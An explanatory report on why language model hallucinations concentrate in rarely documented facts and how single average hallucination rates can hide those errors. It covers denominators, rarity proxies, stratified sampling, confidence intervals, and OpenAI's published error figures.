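# Why language model hallucinations concentrate in rare and seldom-checked facts, and what a low average error rate conceals

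## What a hallucination rate counts and what makes a fact rare

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a vast body of text to predict the next word, and it answers questions by predicting one word after another. Some of its answers are false but just as fluent as the true ones, and researchers call these hallucinations. Developers and testers usually summarize the problem with one percentage per model, the hallucination rate, which averages over questions that vary widely in difficulty.

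Some facts appear in text far more often than others, as the authorship of scientific papers shows. Many web pages name Ashish Vaswani as first author of "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. "Is this tragic or comic", by H. White, has no citations. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 and 2025 on who wrote 9,108 papers, ranging from famous to obscure. For each paper, the study pooled the true and generated names and calculated the share that did not match. Among papers with no more than two citations, that share exceeded 98% for every model. Among the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The conditions were harsh, since the models could not search and the prompt demanded a list of names with no option to decline.

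### What counts as a hallucination

In this report, a hallucination is a false factual statement that a model presents as true, including an invented source, name or code. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines it similarly, as a plausible but false statement. In its example, a widely used chatbot was asked for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and gave three different titles, all wrong.

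Other researchers define hallucination differently. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, count only output that conflicts with the model's training text or with the material in the prompt. On their definition, a model that repeats a mistake from its training text is wrong but has not hallucinated. The distinction is clear but hard to apply, because few developers publish their training text. Bang and colleagues therefore draw questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models were trained on. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reserve the word for confident errors, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge does not count. On SimpleQA, a widely used test of short factual questions, a hedge does not excuse an error. Under the grading rules in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), a reply that names the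 right footballer but adds that another may have scored too is marked incorrect.

Errors about the world differ even more from contradictions of a document the user supplied, which Bang and colleagues call intrinsic hallucinations. Anyone with the document can check for these, and leaderboards built on summarisation measure them. The model summarises a text and loses marks for anything the text does not support. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported hallucination rates of 4.8% for Grok 4 and 2.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one such leaderboard, run by the company Vectara. *AA-Omniscience*, a test of specialist knowledge by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), also reported a hallucination rate for Grok 4, but it was 64%. Summarising a page requires no knowledge of obscure facts, so a low rate on that task is no evidence of how often a model gets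 such facts wrong.

A hallucination rate depends on the conditions of the test as well as its subject. In a closed-book test, the model answers from its parameters, the internal numbers adjusted in training, without search or supplied documents. With retrieval, the model can use documents fetched by web search or from a database. Tests also differ in whether they invite, permit or rule out abstention, in which the model says it does not know instead of answering.

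### The denominator

The rates of 4.8% and 64% differ partly because they have different denominators. Suppose a model is given 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on 30. Its 10 errors are 10% of all questions, 14% of the 70 it attempted, and 25% of the 40 it did not answer correctly.

All three measures are in use. OpenAI divided errors by all questions when it evaluated its ChatGPT agent. Bang and colleagues divide by attempts. Jackson and colleagues divide by the questions not answered correctly, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. OpenAI has also published the shares of right answers, errors and abstentions for two of its models on SimpleQA, from which all three rates can be calculated.

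| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Errors per question | Errors per attempt | Errors per question not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 14% | 25% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |

The two real models have about the same amount of knowledge and differ mainly in how often they guess. The last column shows this difference most clearly, but a high score there can be needlessly alarming. A model that gets 95 questions right, 5 wrong and never abstains scores 100%. The column measures the tendency to guess, so a reader who wants to know how often an answer will be false needs the errors per attempt.

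Long answers have to be counted differently because a single response may contain a dozen claims. A tester can divide the false claims by all claims, or count the responses that contain at least one false claim. OpenAI did both on ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. For its model o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the main GPT-5 model, the figures were 9.6% and 11.6%. The two rates are not interchangeable. An o3 response contained roughly nine claims, so if errors were scattered at random, about seven responses in ten would have contained at least one. The reported 22.0% is far lower, which suggests that errors cluster in some responses, that many of them are minor, or both.

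A hallucination rate also depends on which questions the testers choose. SimpleQA required most of its questions to draw a false answer from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, so a model's 26% error rate there does not estimate how often that model errs in ordinary use.

### What makes a fact rare

A fact is rare if it seldom appears in the text a model learned from. Rare facts are collectively called the long tail, because a chart of subjects ranked by frequency drops steeply after the first few and then stays low and flat for a long way. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web text as roughly following a power law, in which a small fraction of facts occur very often and most hardly occur at all.

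*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) ranked some 7.5 million titles in the film database IMDb by number of user votes. The top 767 titles received a third of all votes, the next 4,113 received another third, and the remaining 99.94% of titles shared the last third. Citations of scientific papers are also uneven, though less so. In the collection of 1.92 million papers from which Zhong and colleagues drew their sample, the median paper had seven citations and 37% had two or fewer.

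Votes and citations, though, reflect attention rather than training text. The developers of the OLMo models publish everything they train on, so Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) could study the text itself in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They counted mentions of people, places, organisations, works of art and products in 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and found a long tail in all five categories.

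The shape matters because each training passage nudges the model's parameters a little towards predicting that passage. A fact repeated in thousands of documents gets thousands of nudges, but a fact in one obscure document gets very few, and Badhe and colleagues describe how later updates from more common material can overwrite them. A model can still learn rare material that follows a pattern, such as the spelling of an uncommon word, but a pet's birthday, to take OpenAI's example, follows no pattern.

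For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can count how often a fact appeared in the training text, so researchers use a rarity proxy, a countable quantity that ought to rise and fall with that frequency. The most direct proxy is a count of documents in an open collection of training text. For the question of where Dante was born, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They read a sample of 300 such documents for other questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question, 27% contained something relevant but not enough, and about 40% were irrelevant. Counting both names was still useful because, among questions whose two names appeared together fewer than five times, a count of either name alone no longer tracked accuracy. Counts from one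 open collection also agreed closely with counts from another, which gives some support for using them to study models whose training text is secret.

Page views are much easier to obtain than exact counts of mentions. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page for that reason in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, and many later tests have done the same. But page views measure readers' interest, and people may read a lot about someone who has had little written about them. Mozafari and colleagues compared views with their exact counts using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put things in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was 0.76 overall but only 0.10 among the rarest subjects. The overall figure makes page views look more accurate than they are, because the sample consisted of the 200 most and 200 least mentioned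 subjects of each type, and almost any sensible measure can tell those extremes apart. The narrow range within the rare group also lowers the correlation there. Even so, page views seem able to separate famous subjects from obscure ones but nearly useless for ranking the obscure ones.

Two other checks fit that reading. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.70, over 22 models, between a name's page views and the probability a model assigns to it, which indicates how familiar the name is. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) finds a correlation of only 0.35 between page views and how often names appear in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. Results from tests that use different proxies are therefore hard to compare, particularly for rare facts.

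Citation counts suit scientific papers, and Zhong and colleagues tested them against other measures before relying on them. However, a paper may collect many of its citations after a model's training has ended. Search hit counts are less reliable. The uncited paper "Is this tragic or comic" returned 49.3 million results because its short title is also an ordinary phrase. Zhong and colleagues found a clear trend only after discarding the highest fifth of hit counts in every citation group.

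Searching an open collection for an exact string avoids the unpredictability of a search engine but introduces other errors. Such a search misses a title with different capitals or punctuation. It also misses the American football team Buffalo Bills wherever a writer calls them "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also returns the city and the animal. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, measured these errors on Wikipedia by labelling every mention with the thing it refers to. As they retrieved more passages per subject, the share of exact matches that concerned the right subject fell to 84%, and adding nicknames and ignoring capitals lowered it to 27%. With their own labels, the share stayed above 97%. They also used the labels to count the passages that mention subject and answer together, and this count predicted the accuracy of a model they had trained themselves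 better than page views did.

A question can be hard because its subject is obscure, or because it asks for an obscure attribute of a famous subject. Most proxies blur this distinction. Trinity College, Oxford, is well known, but when Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 for its sister college, the model named Balliol instead of Churchill College, Cambridge. A measure based on Trinity's page views would class this question as easy. A model can also confuse an obscure subject with a famous namesake. Asked who wrote the 1996 book *Choke*, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with that title, instead of Stuart Woods.

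The kind of attribute matters too, though not in a simple way. Sun and colleagues re-sorted their general-knowledge questions by how common the relationship was and found no consistent pattern across models. However, only 522 questions were about common relationships, compared with 8,610 about rare ones, and rare relationships often concern famous subjects. Mallen and colleagues found that models did well on a subject's country even when the subject was obscure, probably because a name often indicates the country. A film's title offers no such clue to its director, and accuracy on those questions rose with the film's popularity.

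If a model abstains more often on obscure subjects, its error rate on them can be lower as a share of all questions but higher as a share of the questions it answers. In the 2023 results of Sun and colleagues, GPT-4 abstained on 36% of questions about the most popular subjects and 65% of those about the least popular. Its errors fell from 23% to 16% of all questions, but rose from 37% to 46% of the questions it answered.

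### Three views

Researchers interpret average hallucination rates in three ways. Badhe and colleagues argue that current evaluation practices obscure failures on rare knowledge, and Yona and colleagues warn that tests of common knowledge can mask them. On this view, a low average hides the errors that matter. A second view is that the most useful average is over questions people actually ask. OpenAI measured this on ChatGPT traffic and found a lower rate for GPT-5 than for its predecessors. The third view, which OpenAI's researchers have also advanced, is that hallucinations come from guessing, because training and scoring reward an attempt over an admission of ignorance. On this view, a model that abstained when unsure could lack a rare fact without stating a false one.

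The views differ on whether rarity still predicts error in current models, whether rare facts are absent from a model or stored but hard to retrieve, and whether search removes the errors. They also differ on how often people ask about rare things and how often they check the answers.

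## The view that a low average hides the errors that matter

The argument that a low average error rate hides the errors that matter has four premises. Language models' errors cluster in rare facts. People need the most help with those facts, because they already know the common ones or can find them in seconds. People are also least able to tell when an answer about a rare fact is false. Finally, some of these errors do serious harm. If all four premises hold, a model can have a low hallucination rate and still give its users false answers where those answers do the most harm.

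In their survey of earlier research, Badhe and colleagues write that reporting a single aggregate score "actively conceals long-tail failures". They give two reasons. Many standard tests take their questions from exams or Wikipedia trivia, so they contain few rare facts. Errors on those few then barely change the average. As an example, the survey cites GPT-4's score at the 90th percentile on the US bar exam. The exam tests general legal reasoning, but lawyers also need local rules and seldom-cited cases, and the same models often invent citations when a question depends on these.

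### Evidence for the premises

The authorship study by Zhong and colleagues supports the first premise, and so does a test of longer answers. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues had GPT-5, a 2025 model, describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, and checked each claim against the subject's Wikipedia page. Depending on the category, the page supported 74% to 88% of claims about the most viewed subjects and 50% to 63% of claims about the least viewed.

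American courts illustrate the other three premises. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that judges have recognised that people without a lawyer have the most to gain from a program that drafts legal documents. These people lack access to the commercial databases lawyers use to look up cases, and many do not know that a model can invent a case. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. Some came from lawyers, several of whom told the court that they had lacked the time to check. Judges have imposed heavier sanctions because lighter ones did not deter people. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) found that models were more accurate on prominent cases and jurisdictions than on others, and warned that this gap could worsen disparities in access to legal services.

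The court filings are less informative about rarity itself. Liu and colleagues also gave 92 drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models released between 2023 and late 2025 and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that were fabricated or mismatched fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it cited had been cited over 500 times. The GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases, with a median as low as 105, but had the lowest error rates. A better model can evidently cite more obscure cases and still invent fewer. But Liu and colleagues point out that obscure cases are harder to verify, and newer models cite more cases per document, so checking can take more work even as the error rate falls.

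### Hidden stratification

Badhe and colleagues take their argument about averages from medical imaging. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) gave the name "hidden stratification" to data containing unrecognised subsets of cases, some of which a model may handle much worse than its overall score suggests.

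Their clearest example is a model built to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. It scored 0.87 overall on how well it ranked X-rays with the condition above those without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A radiologist reviewed the cases the model had missed and noticed that many showed no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on X-rays with a drain and 0.77 on those without one. Drains appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, so they dominated the overall score. The patients without drains were the untreated ones, for whom the condition can be fatal.

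But a model can also do well on a small subset. In a collection of limb X-rays, metal hardware accounted for only 11% of the abnormal cases but was the easiest abnormality to detect, with a score of 0.98. Degenerative joint disease accounted for 43% and scored 0.76. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues attribute the lower score to poor labels and the disease's subtle appearance, and they doubt that missing it would do patients much harm. Anyone who applies the idea to language models therefore has to show that the models do worse on rare facts and that those errors matter.

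Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find subsets of cases on which a model performs poorly. Testers can label the subsets in advance, look for patterns among the model's mistakes, or have an algorithm group similar cases and compare the groups' error rates. Testers of language models can label subsets in advance using a proxy for rarity, such as page views. This is the most systematic of the three methods, but it finds only subsets that somebody has thought of.

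A more recent audit, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026), put 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to five open models that answer in words. Each of the seven findings tested had equal numbers of positive and negative cases. MedGemma had the best overall accuracy, at 70%. It found 95% of atelectasis cases, in which part of a lung loses its air, but reported the condition in 68% of X-rays that did not show it. It found only 38% of pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs). Two other models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, found none of the 432 pneumothoraces. Their explanations were fluent, and sometimes described the sign of a collapsed lung before denying that it was present.

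Those two models are a striking example but weak evidence against relying on averages, because their overall accuracy of 53% and 52% was already close to the 50% expected from guessing. MedGemma illustrates the problem better because its overall score is respectable but doesn't show which findings it handles badly.

According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, the US Food and Drug Administration now treats performance on relevant subsets as an important requirement for approving medical AI. But Badhe and colleagues find that language model leaderboards rarely report results by subset.

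### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. Suppose 95% of the questions people ask a model are about common facts, and it gets 1% of these wrong. The other 5% are about rare facts, and it gets 40% of those wrong. Suppose also that users catch 80% of the errors on common facts and 10% of the errors on rare facts. For 10,000 questions, the results would be as follows.

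| | Common facts | Rare facts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Errors | 95 | 200 | 295 |
| Errors users catch | 76 | 20 | 96 |
| Undetected errors | 19 | 180 | 199 |

The average error rate is 2.95%. About two thirds of the errors concern rare facts, although only one question in 20 does. Rare facts account for about 90% of undetected errors.

The average also poorly reflects some users' experience. A person with an unusual specialism who asks about rare facts 60% of the time would see an error rate of 24.4% from the same model, and could not tell this from the 2.95% average.

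Suppose the developer cuts the error rate on common facts from 1% to 0.2% and leaves the rate on rare facts unchanged. Errors on common facts fall from 95 to 19, and the average error rate drops by about a quarter, to 2.19%. Undetected errors fall by only about 8%, from 199 to 184, because users were already catching most of the errors this removed. If the developer had instead removed 76 errors on rare facts, the average would have dropped by the same amount, but undetected errors would have fallen by 34%. A developer who aims to lower the average has no reason to prefer the second improvement, and may well find the first easier.

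### The general formula

The same calculation works for any number of strata, a stratum being a group of questions of similar rarity that testers score separately from the rest. The expected harm per question is

H = Σ (w × e × u × h),

where the sum runs over the strata. For each stratum, w is its share of use, e is the error rate, u is the chance that an error goes undetected, and h is the average harm from an undetected error. An ordinary hallucination rate is the sum of w × e alone. It therefore treats every error as equally likely to escape notice and equally harmful.

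The second premise, the need for help, can affect two terms in the formula. People who need help with rare facts may ask about them more often, which raises w, or may suffer more from a wrong answer, which raises h. The formula leaves out the time people spend catching errors. In the legal cases, even the false citations that were caught took up the time of opposing lawyers and judges.

Testers rarely measure u. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) observes that the usual classifications of hallucinations compare a text with a reference and ignore the reader. A false statement that the user notices and discounts gets the same label as one the user acts on. The chance of detection depends on the user as much as on the question, since a specialist may immediately spot an error that a newcomer could never find.

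Some medical tests do include h, but their weights rest on judgement. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of advice on clinical cases, counts a moderate harm as eight mild ones and a severe harm as 24. Its developers tried a range of weights and chose these to keep the ranking of models stable, rather than to match the damage to patients. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) scores medical answers for risky language and weights discouraging someone from seeking care more heavily than general expressions of urgency. Its developers set the weights by hand and say they reflect relative severity but are not calibrated estimates of harm. The choice of weights can determine the result. In the worked example, if an undetected error on a rare fact did on average a tenth of the harm of one on a common fact, the two strata would contribute almost equally to the total.

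### How many rare questions a test needs

The worked example took the error rates as given, but a tester has to measure them, and most tests contain too few rare questions to measure the error rate on rare facts precisely. A 500-question test with the same share of rare questions as the example has about 25 of them. If the model gets 10 of those wrong, its estimated error rate on rare facts is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true error rates reasonably consistent with that result) runs from 21% to 61%.

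Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either side of 40% would require about 370 rare questions (1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 369). A random sample from ordinary use would need about 7,400 questions to include that many rare ones.

With samples this small, the method for calculating the interval matters. The textbook formula assumes that the average of many samples follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, implying certainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For 10 errors in 25 questions, the Wilson interval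 runs from 23% to 59%. The range of 21% to 61% comes from the exact method, which they consider too cautious. They also warn that a large benchmark has the same problem if it consists of small sub-tasks, because each sub-task needs its own interval.

A better solution is to fill a quota of questions for each stratum instead of sampling in proportion to use. Zhong and colleagues did this for scientific papers. They divided eight fields into 13 citation ranges each, and took up to 100 papers from each of the resulting 104 strata. Their 95% confidence intervals within strata averaged ±6.5 percentage points. Highly cited papers were the scarce ones in their collection. Only 178 of the 1.92 million papers had more than 4,096 citations, so a simple random sample of the same size would have contained about one of them.

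When a test is filled by quota, its plain average no longer describes real use, so each stratum's result has to be weighted by its share of real use. *Coverage, Not Averages* (Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues, 2026), a study of document search tests, shows how to calculate the error in the unweighted average. For each stratum, the tester subtracts its share of real use from its share of the test, multiplies the difference by the stratum's score, and adds up the results. In the worked example, a test with 1% rare questions instead of 5% would report an error rate of 1.39%. A test with no rare questions would report 1%, and adding more common questions would make that wrong figure look more precise.

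In one collection of medical documents, Klearman and colleagues found 26 groups of topics that held 17.3% of the documents but received 1.1% of the test queries. One group, on immune cells, had 122 documents and a single query. When nobody knows what share of real use falls in each stratum, they recommend treating the result for each stratum as the main finding.

Even accurate shares would describe only one population of users. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development, and the ranking of models changed from topic to topic. Votes measure preference, which is a poor guide to truth, but an average hallucination rate also depends on the mix of questions. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people set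 their own weights for each topic. They also ran into the sampling problem when they divided the prompts into more and smaller groups, as the confidence intervals widened and models became harder to tell apart.

### Comparing strata fairly

Separate results for common and rare facts can also mislead if the strata differ in something besides rarity, such as the base rate, which is the share of cases in a stratum that are positive. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, found this problem in a test of whether two company records belong to the same owner. The correct answer was yes for 97.3% of pairs in one stratum and 10.2% in another. Gupta considered scoring each stratum by F1, which combines the share of true matches that a method finds with the share of its claimed matches that are right. A program that labeled every pair a match would have scored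 98.6 in the first stratum and 18.5 in the second, despite having no skill. Two of Gupta's early results turned out to reflect only this effect.

Tests of hallucination detectors, programs that flag false answers, can mislead in the same way. With the error rates in the worked example, a detector that flagged every answer as false would score an F1 of 57 on rare facts and 2 on common ones, so it would appear to work far better on rare facts. Instead of F1, Gupta reported the share of true matches found in each stratum, because that share does not depend on how many negative cases the stratum contains. It does not measure false alarms, so Gupta reported those separately for the whole test.

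Strata can also differ in the kinds of question they contain. Suppose a model errs on 10% of questions about a person's country and 60% of questions about a film's director, however famous the subject. If director questions make up 80% of the rare stratum and 20% of the common one, the error rates will be 50% and 20%, even though rarity has no effect on either kind of question. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in predictions about groups of people, even the best possible model usually scores differently on groups whose data differ. Its remedies include weighting the results so that the groups have the same mix of cases. Kale and Bajwa avoided the problem by sampling the same number of images for every combination of finding, answer, sex and age band.

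There is less evidence for checking claims about rare subjects. A short Wikipedia page may not mention a true claim, and a checker that relies on the page will count the claim as unsupported. When Braslavski and colleagues added other Wikipedia pages found by search, the share of GPT-5's claims counted as supported fell from 74% to 66% for the most viewed rivers and rose from 50% to 53% for the least viewed. The gap shrank from 24 points to 13, although the answers were the same. It also narrowed for disasters and cars, but did not disappear. Extra pages can bring in irrelevant text and confuse the checker, so the smaller gap is not necessarily more accurate. Obscure subjects also share names more often (English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers), and a checker can easily consult the wrong page.

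### Where the argument could fail

The conclusion follows from the four premises by arithmetic. For any model and any subject, an average error rate weights each group of questions by its share of the total, so it can stay low even when a small group has a high error rate. Whether this happens with language models in use depends on the premises, which are all empirical.

If rare facts make up 5% of questions, they account for most errors only when their error rate is more than 19 times that of common facts. The worked example assumed a ratio of 40. Braslavski and colleagues found that, for GPT-5, unsupported claims were only about 1.6 to 3.1 times as frequent for the least viewed subjects as for the most viewed, when judged against each subject's own page. At those ratios, the 5% of questions about rare facts would produce 8% to 14% of the errors. The ratio for individual facts is probably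 higher, because a long description of a famous river includes obscure details as well as common knowledge. But these results do not support the claim that most errors in everyday use concern rare facts.

The argument is stronger for a user who often asks about rare facts. If 60% of a user's questions concern rare facts, those questions will account for most of the errors even if the model is no less accurate on them than on common ones.

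Checking matters nearly as much. With the detection rates in the example, rare facts account for most undetected errors once their error rate is about four times that of common facts, rather than 19 times. Those detection rates are guesses, though, and people may instead accept familiar-sounding answers without thinking and look up strange ones. If users caught 10% of errors on common facts and 80% of those on rare ones, rare facts would account for only a third of the undetected errors in the example, even with a 40% error rate on rare facts.

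## The view that an average over real use is informative and improving

The case for averaging over real use is that people deciding how far to trust a chatbot want to know how often its answers are wrong, and only a sample of ordinary questions can show that. Supporters of this view can accept that models do worse on obscure facts and still count those facts only as often as people ask about them.

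A model's error rate can be much higher on a test built from hard questions than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety-testing report released with the model, gives both rates for gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers. Without web access, it answered 40% of SimpleQA questions wrongly. With web browsing on, 4.5% of its claims were wrong on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. Some of the gap comes from browsing and from counting claims instead of questions. But SimpleQA's questions were also selected to be hard, and people rarely choose their own questions for difficulty.

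The two tests also suggest different amounts of progress. On SimpleQA, the previous reasoning model, o3, got 46% of questions wrong, so GPT-5 looks only slightly better. On ChatGPT prompts, the share of wrong claims fell from 12.7% with o3 to 4.5% with GPT-5. Browsing cannot fully explain this drop, because o3 could also browse on those prompts. When OpenAI asked both models for biographies with browsing off, the share of wrong claims still fell from 24.2% to 3.7%.

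A likely reason is that a model writing a long answer can choose what to mention. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of questions correctly, against 54% for o3, but in a long answer it could leave out details it was unsure of. OpenAI also published the number of correct claims per response, from which the number of wrong ones can be calculated. Wrong claims fell from about 1.1 to 0.3 per response, while correct claims fell only from 7.7 to 7.2. Users got nearly as much information with far fewer errors, but SimpleQA results barely reflect that improvement.

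### How OpenAI measures errors in ChatGPT

OpenAI has each model respond to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A second language model, the grader, extracts the factual claims from each response, checks them using web search, and marks errors as major or minor. In the GPT-5 card, the claim rate counts both kinds of error, while the response rate counts only major ones.

The card describes in more detail a similar procedure for two public tests, LongFact and FActScore, which require long answers about concepts, objects and people. o3 first lists every factual claim in the response that is relevant to the prompt. Separate copies of o3 then receive the claims in batches of ten, with the prompt and the full response, search the web, and mark each claim true, false or unsure.

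To validate the grader used on ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI had people independently judge extracted claims, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that the people had missed.

### The published rates

OpenAI repeated the measurement in December 2025 for its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. The table combines the August results with the December chart values reported in Lyubimova's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%*. All the models could browse the web.

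| Model | Date of card | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2025 | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | August 2025 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | August 2025 | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking | December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

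The two rows for gpt-5-thinking show that rates from different cards are not comparable. Between August and December, its share of wrong claims fell by three quarters, but its share of responses with a major error rose by half. OpenAI retests the latest version of each older model, so the model may have changed a little, but that alone is unlikely to have moved the two measures so far in opposite directions. More probably, the prompts changed or the grader began to divide responses into more claims.

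In the December figures alone, GPT-5.2's error rate is 27% lower than GPT-5's, and GPT-5.1's is slightly higher than either. In the card, OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 performs on par with its predecessors or slightly better. Comparing GPT-5.2's 0.8% with the 4.5% from August would suggest that errors had fallen by 82% in four months.

Much of that improvement depended on search. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports that the share of responses with errors fell from 8.8% for GPT-5.1 to 6.1% for GPT-5.2 with search, but only from 12.7% to 12.0% without it. Mashable's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025) gives the card's figure for GPT-5.2 without browsing as 10.9%, which is somewhat better. Mashable called this the "average hallucination rate" without naming a denominator, but the article's matching figure with browsing is 5.8%, so it is evidently a share of responses.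 Reading it as a share of claims would greatly overstate how much of an answer is false.

### How a claim rate below 1% fits with more faulty responses

GPT-5.2's two error rates, 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses, are compatible because a response contains many claims. Suppose a model writes 100 responses of 20 claims each, and 16 of the 2,000 claims, or 0.8%, are false. Then 16% of responses contain an error if each false claim is in a different response, but only 6% do if the false claims are concentrated in six responses.

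If each of n claims has the same independent chance p of being false, the share of responses with at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.8%, that share is about 8% for ten claims and 21% for thirty. The share is lower when false claims cluster in the same responses and when minor errors are not counted.

Every response with a major error contains at least one false claim, so the published rates imply that 100 GPT-5.2 responses contained at least 5.8 false claims on average. If false claims were 0.8% of all claims, the responses averaged at least seven claims each.

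The rate that matters depends on how the person uses the answer. The claim rate is roughly the risk for someone looking up a single date in a long response, but someone who pastes the whole response into a report needs the response rate.

### From representative prompts to difficult ones

By April 2026, OpenAI had changed the test to use conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that these conversations were not representative of traffic. It reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. The first figure probably means 23% fewer errors, since a model that already gets more than 81% of its claims right cannot become 23% more likely to be correct.

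In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) added a measure of whether a model repeats the specific error a user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models released, did so significantly less often than GPT-5.5, though it made only slightly fewer errors overall. Flagged conversations are also the only hallucination test in OpenAI's September *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and in the company's two October cards for related models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

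Testing on difficult cases is useful because, when errors are uncommon, a representative sample has to be very large to reveal a difference between two models. But testing on flagged conversations weakens the case for the average, because an ordinary user can no longer infer from the error rate how often to expect an error.

The set also selects for errors that people can catch, because a conversation enters it only if a user noticed something wrong and reported it. The grader checks the new model's whole response and may find errors nobody had noticed, but the set excludes conversations in which nobody noticed any error, and those most concern critics of averages. The selection may also overstate how much new models have improved, since each conversation was included because an older model failed on it.

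### High-stakes prompts

OpenAI partly answers the objection that averages ignore how harmful an error is by testing its models separately on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. When it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT, it reported that the model made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, and 37.3% fewer on conversations that users had flagged (Peters, *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*).

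OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, compares two newer models with GPT-5.5 Instant on the high-stakes prompts, flagged conversations, and ordinary conversations with a lot of factual content. GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly 60% lower error rates on all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had over 60% lower rates on the high-stakes prompts and about 30% lower on the others. For both models, error rates fell about as much or more on the high-stakes prompts as on the other two sets, which suggests that the improvement was not limited to trivial errors.

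If the prompts and the grader stayed the same between the two releases, the reductions compound, and GPT-5.6 Sol makes about 81% fewer errors on high-stakes prompts than GPT-5.3 Instant did. That estimate calls for caution because GPT-5's figures jumped between cards. Relative reductions also don't show the absolute error rate. A 60% reduction could take the rate from 20% to 8% or from 2% to 0.8%, a difference that would matter to a patient. OpenAI cautions that the August values do not reflect how common errors are in ordinary use.

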